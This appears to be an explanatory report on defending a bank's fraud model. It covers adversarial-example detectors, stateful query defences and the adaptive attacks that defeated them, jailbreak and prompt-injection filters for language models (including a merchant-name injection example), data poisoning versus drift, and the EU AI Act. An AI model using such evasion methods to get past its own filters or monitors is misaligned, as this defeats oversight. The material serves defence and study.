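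Detectors of this kind have performed poorly on images. Carlini and Wagner fooled many of the ten they tested even without using any knowledge of the defence. They concluded that adversarial examples do not inherently differ from natural images in the ways earlier researchers had described.

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, showed why good detection would be surprising. Suppose a detector either rejects or correctly classifies every altered version of an input x within distance ε, and accepts and correctly classifies x itself. Such a detector can be turned into a classifier that gives the right answer for every alteration within ε/2:

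1. Take an altered input x′ within ε/2 of x. If the detector accepts it, use the detector's answer.
2. If the detector rejects it, search within ε/2 of x′ for any input that the detector accepts. At least one exists, because x is in that range.
3. Use the detector's answer for the input found. That input is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x, so the answer is correct.

For images, the search in step 2 usually takes far too long for this to be a practical way to build a classifier, but researchers can use it to judge claims about detectors. A detector with 90% accuracy against changes of up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 would imply a classifier with 90% accuracy against changes of up to 4/255. The best classifier at the time reached about 79%. Tramèr applied this comparison to 14 published detectors and found that 12 implied classifiers far better than any that existed. Later tests broke many of these detectors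 completely.

The argument doesn't rule out good detectors, since someone might yet build a much better classifier. It also applies only to detectors that look at a single input, so it doesn't cover a bank that also uses the card's history or the sender's identity.

### Why most alarms are false

In the earlier example of a gate that faced 50 hostile payments a day, only about 4% of the payments it stopped were hostile. The share falls further when attacks are rarer. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 payments is hostile, and that the detector flags 90% of hostile payments and 1% of harmless ones. Of the day's 100,000 payments, 10 are hostile and the detector flags 9 of them. It also flags about 1,000 of the 99,990 harmless payments. The probability that a flagged payment is hostile is

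P(hostile | flagged) = (0.9 × 0.0001) / (0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.9999) ≈ 0.9%

Fewer than 1 flag in 100 is therefore a real attack. Catching all 10 hostile payments would hardly change this, because 10 of about 1,010 flags is still less than 1%. The bank would have to cut the false-alarm rate to about 0.009%, or 9 harmless payments flagged a day, for half of the flags to be correct.

Flagging a payment only when two detectors agree could reduce false alarms. If each detector flagged 1% of harmless payments and their errors were independent, both would flag only about 10 harmless payments a day. Both would also flag about 8 of the 10 hostile ones, so nearly half of the joint flags would be correct. In practice, the errors probably wouldn't be independent. For example, both detectors may flag a customer who buys an expensive camera on holiday.

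The right response to a flag also depends on these numbers. Blocking 1,000 honest customers to stop 9 frauds would be hard to justify, but asking every flagged customer to confirm the payment on their phone might be acceptable.

### Comparing a request with earlier ones

A thief who doesn't know what a bank's fraud model will accept has to experiment. The bank might decline €900 at an electronics shop, then €600, then €400, before the thief tries €240. Each request looks plausible alone, but the sequence suggests that someone is looking for the limit.

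Query-sequence detection looks for such patterns by comparing each new request with individual earlier ones. It raises an alarm when a few requests are too similar, whereas a drift detector does so when two large groups differ, so ordinary traffic dilutes the signal much less. The thief's four attempts are 0.004% of a day's payments, far too few for a drift test to detect, but they may be all of the card's payments that day. The bank can also act before the next attempt instead of waiting for the daily comparison.

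Chen and colleagues built an early detector of this kind for images. It stores each account's recent queries in compressed form and measures the average distance from each new query to the 50 most similar stored ones. If that distance falls below a threshold, the bank or other operator can close the account. The researchers set the threshold so that it would flag 0.1% of ordinary training images sent in random order.

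| Attack | Average queries for one success | Average detections |
|---|---|---|
| NES, which estimates how small changes affect the model's answer | 325,200 | 6,377 |
| Boundary Attack, which follows the model's decision boundary | 14,720 | 288 |

Both attacks eventually succeeded every time, so the defence depends on making new accounts expensive. If the operator closes the account after each detection and a new one costs €10, the second attack costs about €2,900 per successful image. Versions of the first attack that disguised their queries still triggered at least 100 detections on average.

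The detector misses an attacker who makes no test queries, such as a thief who tries payments on a substitute model until one is misclassified. A ring with 50 stolen cards can also evade the detector by using each card only once, so that no card builds up a history.

*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) compares each query with recent queries from all users, to catch attackers who spread their queries across multiple accounts. The system turns each image into a set of short fingerprints, so that similar images share many of them, and rejects a query that matches an earlier one too closely. It detected most attacks within 2 to 6 queries and the Boundary Attack within 40. When it rejected every query it detected, no attack succeeded, even if the attacker kept trying.

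Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, later tested four such defences, including Blacklight, against attackers who adapted to them. The attackers' success rate, which had been almost 0% against the best defence, rose to almost 100% against all four on several datasets. The earlier tests had included some adaptive attacks, but these were too weak to expose the problem.

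An attacker learns something about the defence from any rejection. Chen and colleagues suggest waiting for a random number of further queries before closing an account, so the attacker can't tell which query triggered detection. Waiting makes sense if the attacker is only testing images, but at the bank, the attacker would steal a payment with every further query that succeeds.

### False alarms from similar harmless requests

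A second reason not to judge requests by comparing single pairs is that harmless requests can also be very similar, which can cause false alarms (*Query Provenance Analysis*, 2024). *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) describes a detector's similarity threshold as the point at which it rejects a request or closes an account. A stricter threshold catches more disguised attacks but also stops more honest users.

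Lee, Fang and Chang (2026) found in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* that successive frames from a security camera caused most of Blacklight's false alarms at its standard settings. When they adjusted the settings to remove the false alarms, Blacklight's average detection rate fell from 91% to 54% on large photographs and from 97% to 67% on small ones.

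Their own detector first collects similar queries, then adds a second stage that checks whether the model's scores for them follow a pattern over time. An attacker chooses each query partly based on earlier answers, so the scores tend to move in one direction. Scores for camera frames should vary without that pattern. On average, the detector found essentially all attack queries, with a reported false-positive rate of 0% on small photographs and 6% on large ones.

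The 6% rate is hard to interpret because the paper defines it in one place as the share of harmless queries that the detector flags, and in another as the share of flagged queries that are harmless. Each test mixed 50 attack queries with 7,000 harmless ones. Under the first definition, the detector would wrongly flag about 420 queries for every 50 attack queries it caught, which would make it unusable as a gate for a bank. Under the second, it would wrongly flag only about 3, which would be excellent.

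Payments are harder to screen than photographs. Thousands of customers may pay the same bus fare on the same morning, so comparing every payment with everyone else's would produce constant matches. It makes more sense to compare payments within one card, device or delivery address. Even then, an honest customer who has reached a spending limit may retry with smaller amounts, just as the thief did. The model's scores would fall similarly in both cases, so the second stage might not distinguish between them.

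Evidence from outside image recognition is limited but encouraging. *MalProtect* (2023) protects malware classifiers by analysing sequences of queries in several ways instead of relying on one similarity measure. Attackers evaded the unprotected classifiers more than 70% of the time on average, and evaded earlier query-sequence defences more than 60% of the time in most cases. They evaded MalProtect at most about 18% of the time. Earlier defences failed, which is a good reason to repeat such tests with attackers who know the new system.

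If the €240 payment passes all these checks, the fraud model scores it. The bank then approves it, asks for more proof of identity or blocks it, and adds the result to the card's history for the next comparison.

### Input filters for language models

Systems built on language models often have a similar gate, a filter that screens each message before it reaches the model. It checks for jailbreaks, which are messages meant to bypass the model's safety rules, and for prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in text that the model will process.

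These filters face the same difficulty as fraud detectors, because an attacker can keep rewriting a message until one version passes. Kaneko, citing work from 2025, notes that iterative jailbreaks already work this way against input filters. Blocking each successful message doesn't solve the problem, because the attacker can write another with the same effect. Success against a fixed list of known attacks is therefore weak evidence that a filter will stop an attacker who adapts.

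If the filter misses an attack, the bank can still limit the damage by restricting what the model can do. For example, a dishonest merchant might put an instruction in its name, which the bank's language model is supposed to tidy up. If the model can only return a short name and has no access to customer records or the fraud model's settings, the worst likely result is a mislabelled shop.

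## How to tell whether a drift alarm means natural change or an attack

Payments that pass every gate are still included in the day's data, where the drift test may detect a change. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that a model's outputs can change for hostile or harmless reasons, and that either kind of cause can affect the model, its live inputs or its training data. A drift score doesn't distinguish between these cases, so somebody has to look for the cause.

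Suppose the bank's daily job raises an alarm on a Tuesday evening. Gift cards normally make up 1% of payments, or about 1,000 a day, but that day they made up 4%. At least four explanations would fit:

| Explanation | What investigators would probably find | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| A shop is running a promotion | Thousands of long-standing customers and an advertised offer | Retrain as usual |
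| A payment processor is sending wrong merchant codes | Familiar supermarkets listed as gift-card shops | Correct the codes before training |
| Thieves are using stolen cards | Many unrelated cards, whose owners deny the purchases | Block the cards, label the purchases as fraud, then train on them |
| A ring is planting purchases with its own cards | A few new cards, whose owners confirm every purchase | Exclude the purchases and open a security incident |

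Retraining as usual would be a mistake in the last three cases. That includes stolen cards, because most owners would not have complained yet.

### Stopping retraining and keeping the old model

The bank should first stop automatic retraining and leave the approved model in service. It should also save Tuesday's payments and the logs that show where they came from. It should save the reference month's data too, because some pipelines update it automatically.

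This step prevents further damage but doesn't identify the cause. It has no downside at first, because the next training run is scheduled for Sunday and the investigators have more than four days before the model falls behind. They would have no time if the pipeline retrained as soon as an alarm went off.

Keeping the current model is safe only if the model is sound. If a smaller number of suspicious purchases began three weeks ago, the last three models may have learned from them. The bank would then need to roll back to the version before those, if it kept the file. That older model won't recognise fraud tactics that have appeared since. If there is time, the bank would do better to retrain on the same three weeks without the suspect purchases.

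### Finding where the change came from

The investigators can then break the 4,000 purchases down by processor, shop, card, device and delivery address. Wrong merchant codes are usually the easiest explanation to confirm. If the extra purchases all came through one processor, from shops the bank knows are supermarkets, the codes are wrong. The day's total is less useful because, although a promotion might add 3,000 payments and a coding fault would add none, ordinary weekdays can easily differ by more than that.

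Finding a fault doesn't rule out an attack, because an intruder with the processor's login could cause the same error. The bank should ask the processor who changed the codes and why.

Card histories help separate a promotion from planted purchases. If 150 cards opened in the same month made 20 purchases each, a promotion is an unlikely explanation. If 2,900 long-standing customers made the purchases, the cause could be a promotion or a large theft of card details, since stolen cards also have long histories. Thieves might send thousands of gift cards to a dozen email addresses, which shoppers wouldn't do. But careful thieves can use more addresses, so the absence of this pattern doesn't prove the purchases are honest.

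### Labelling a sample and testing the model

Instead of waiting for complaints, the bank should call some cardholders and label their purchases by hand. It should choose them at random from the 4,000 gift-card purchases, not by fraud score. If a share f of the purchases is fraudulent, the probability that a sample of n contains at least one fraud is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If thieves made three-quarters of the purchases, 200 calls would make the fraud obvious. If they made only 1%, 200 calls would have a 13% chance of finding no fraud, and 300 calls would have about a 5% chance.

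If calls to a sample of customers turn up no fraud, large-scale theft is very unlikely. The cause could still be a promotion or a ring planting purchases, because the calls don't expose planted purchases.

The bank should also run the current model on a trusted held-out set, such as 1,000 confirmed frauds never used for training. Neither the model nor the test set should have changed since release, so if the model caught 700 of these frauds then, it should catch the same 700 now. This test cannot detect drift, but the hand-labelled sample shows how well the model handles the new purchases.

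| Result on the trusted set | Result on the new sample | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Same as at release | Accurate | The shift does little harm, so retraining can wait |
| Same as at release | Inaccurate | Customers or thieves are doing something the model hasn't learned |
| Different from release | Accurate or inaccurate | The model file, its software or the test data has changed |

A model with a backdoor would probably still pass both tests. The tests also don't show how the new purchases would affect the next model. To find out, the bank can train two candidate models on an isolated machine, one with the suspect purchases and one without, and compare how they score known gift-card frauds.

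Suppose the average fraud score falls from 50% to 20% when the training data includes the suspect purchases. An attack could cause this, but so could a promotion. If thousands of honest customers have started buying gift cards, any one gift-card purchase really is less likely to be fraudulent. Hu and Duan showed that the data and the model alone may not be enough to tell which happened, so the bank needs other facts, such as who opened the cards.

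### Choosing a response

If the cause is still unclear on Sunday, the bank can quarantine the suspect purchases and train on everything else, which keeps 96% of Tuesday's payments. It could replace the quarantined purchases with gift-card purchases from the reference month, so that the model still has enough examples of this kind.

Some findings, such as an unexplained login at the processor or a model file with the wrong hash, justify declaring a security incident whatever the drift scores are. The joint guidance from NSA, CISA and FBI recommends keeping training data in a signed database and checking its certificate before each training run. If the check fails, the organisation should abort the run and audit the whole database. In an incident, the bank's security staff would also preserve evidence, cancel stolen logins and look for other models trained on the same data.

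Unlike planted purchases, stolen-card purchases should stay in the training data once the bank has labelled them correctly. They are up-to-date examples of fraud, and the next model would be worse without them.

### What a delay costs if the change is natural

Oda's experiments showed that delaying retraining does little harm if the inputs have changed but the model's rule still works. The delay can do far more harm if the relationship between inputs and correct outputs has changed.

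The bank can compare the risks with a simple formula. Let p be the probability of an attack, H the harm from training on the attacker's data, C the daily cost of using an outdated model and d the number of days by which the investigation delays retraining. Waiting is worthwhile if

p · H > (1 − p) · C · d

Suppose that after a natural change, the old model misses 20 more frauds a day than a retrained one would, at €250 each. Delaying retraining by three days then costs €15,000. Suppose also that training on a fraud ring's purchases would let through 100 more frauds a day for two weeks, costing €350,000. Waiting is worthwhile if the probability of an attack is above about 4%.

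This calculation assumes that the investigation would certainly uncover an attack if there were one. If it had a 50% chance of doing so, the required probability would be about 8%. The bank can also reduce the cost of waiting by asking customers to confirm large gift-card purchases on their phones.

In other fields, an outdated model can do harm that is harder to put a price on. The guidance from the NSA, CISA and the FBI gives the example of healthcare, where organisations need to detect and correct drift before it affects patients. A hospital that suspects an attack might have doctors take over the affected decisions while it investigates.

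### Whether sudden changes point to an attack

In May 2025, the NSA, CISA, FBI and cybersecurity agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published guidance that treats the data supply chain, maliciously modified data and data drift as separate risks. To tell drift from poisoning, the agencies advise organisations to monitor how quickly a model's accuracy and performance change. Gradual change is more likely to be drift, while abrupt and dramatic change is more likely to be an attack, because attackers often want large effects quickly.

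The speed of a change is a reasonable first clue to its cause but a poor test. Natural drift can be sudden, as in the guidance's example of a data source that switches from miles to kilometres. The guidance also describes a merger that creates new patterns of access to data, which an AI system might mistake for a security threat. Attacks can also be slow, as the gradual poisoning experiments showed. At the bank, a gift-card promotion could start overnight, while a patient fraud ring could add a few purchases each week, so a rule based on speed would misjudge both.

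Even if sudden changes are more likely than gradual ones to be attacks, most sudden changes may be harmless. Suppose the bank has 40 drift alarms a year and attacks cause two of them. If both attacks and half of the 38 harmless changes are sudden, only 2 of the 21 sudden changes are attacks. A sudden change raises the probability of an attack from 5% to about 10%, which is enough to justify investigating but not to conclude that somebody is attacking the model.

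A wrong diagnosis matters because the guidance recommends regularly updating the model with current data to address drift, but finding and removing suspicious data before training to address poisoning. An organisation that mistakes poisoning for drift could therefore train its model on the poisoned data. The guidance also says to verify and validate the system each time new data or user feedback enters the model, and to protect that data to the same standard as the original training data. These steps would give the bank some protection even when it misreads an alarm.

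### The case for and against using drift alarms for security

Drift alarms are easy to use as a security signal because many teams already have them. *MLOps Security Benchmark*, an engineer's checklist for machine learning pipelines, argues that a sudden shift sometimes means an attacker is probing the model. It recommends alerting the engineers who keep the service running as well as the machine learning team. At the bank, this might only require adding a few people to the alert list, and it could reveal crude attacks such as a large wave of card testing.

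With this approach, a week without an alarm is only weak evidence that no attack took place. Suppose the chance of an attack in any week is 5%, and the drift test detects one attack in ten and raises a false alarm in 5% of weeks without an attack. After a week with no alarm, the chance that an attack took place is still about 4.7%.

Another problem is false alarms, which would occur on about 318 days a year in the earlier example of a model with 40 separately tested features. At four hours per investigation, checking them all would take about 1,270 hours, or most of one person's working year. Staff would probably stop looking closely well before the year ended.

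The engineer also checks whether an attacker is using natural drift as cover. For example, a fraud ring could plant gift-card purchases in December, when the bank expects them to rise and is likely to dismiss the alarm.

One compromise is to send every alarm to the machine learning team and involve security staff only if there is a second warning sign, such as a change confined to a few cards or devices, a rise in rejected requests, or a recent change to a data supplier's login. Security staff would then have fewer alarms to investigate, but they would miss attacks that show no second sign.

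### One pipeline with a drift check but few security gates

The engineer who wrote the checklist also used it to score a heart-disease classifier they had built. The pipeline had a KS drift check, but the model was unsigned, and the service neither authenticated requests nor limited their rate. The drift check ran only once, so it would have missed any later change.

| Stage | Score out of 10 | Main weaknesses |
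|---|---|---|
| Data collection | 4 | No schema check or scan for personal data |
| Version control | 6 | Unsigned code changes, packages pinned by version number |
| Training | 7 | No adversarial training |
| Model registry | 3 | No separate registry or signed model |
| Live service | 7 | No authentication or rate limit |
| Monitoring | 6 | Drift check ran only once |

The scores are one person's judgment, and a 7 seems generous for a live service that accepts requests from anybody. The missing gates would not have been hard to add. The engineer estimated that adding authentication and moving the model to a registry with signed files would each take less than a day, and planned to do these two things first.

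This is very weak evidence about general practice. The classifier was a proof of concept, not a product that a hospital relied on, and one example can't show how many organisations have drift monitoring without security gates. Measuring that would require surveying the same organisations about both. If separate surveys found that 60% had monitoring and 40% had security gates, the share with monitoring but no gates could be anywhere from 20% to 60%.

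### Separate requirements in EU law

The European Union's AI Act has separate rules on security and monitoring for high-risk systems. *Article 15* covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and requires these systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. If a system continues to learn after release, its developers must also limit the risk that biased outputs influence its future inputs.

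Article 15 also requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised outsiders to change their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the protection must include measures to prevent, detect and respond to poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components and adversarial examples. The article doesn't prescribe specific techniques such as signatures or query limits, but a drift detector alone would be hard to defend as prevention.

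The European Commission's *Article 72* requires providers of high-risk AI systems, broadly the companies that develop them or market them under their own name, to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime. They must be able to judge from this data whether the system still meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which include Article 15. A provider that monitors only drift would therefore struggle to show that its protection against attacks still works.

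The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed Article 15 but not Article 72:

| Type of high-risk system | Article 15 applies from | Article 72 formally applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2026 |
| AI covered by the EU product laws in Annex I, Section A | 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2026 |

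Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* accordingly lists Article 72 as applicable to the Annex I systems since August 2026. In practice, the duty probably has no effect yet, because the regulation also postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. In a presentation on the original proposal, reproduced in the Council of the European Union's *Omnibus VII* (2025), the Commission explained that no system counts as high-risk until those rules apply. Other duties for high-risk systems may already be in force, but nobody has to follow them yet. By that reasoning, the monitoring duty in Article 72 will take practical effect on the same dates as Article 15.

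The Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans, including a template, by 2 September 2027. Systems already on the market before the high-risk rules apply will generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design stays the same.

The bank's fraud model may not fall under these rules. The European Commission's *Essential Services* lists credit scoring for consumer loans as high-risk, along with systems that flag possible fraud in applications for public benefits. But a legal piece on financial services published by Mondaq describes an exception for systems used mainly to detect fraud. The bank would probably have to comply with both articles for a model that decides who gets a loan, but not for the one that checks card payments.
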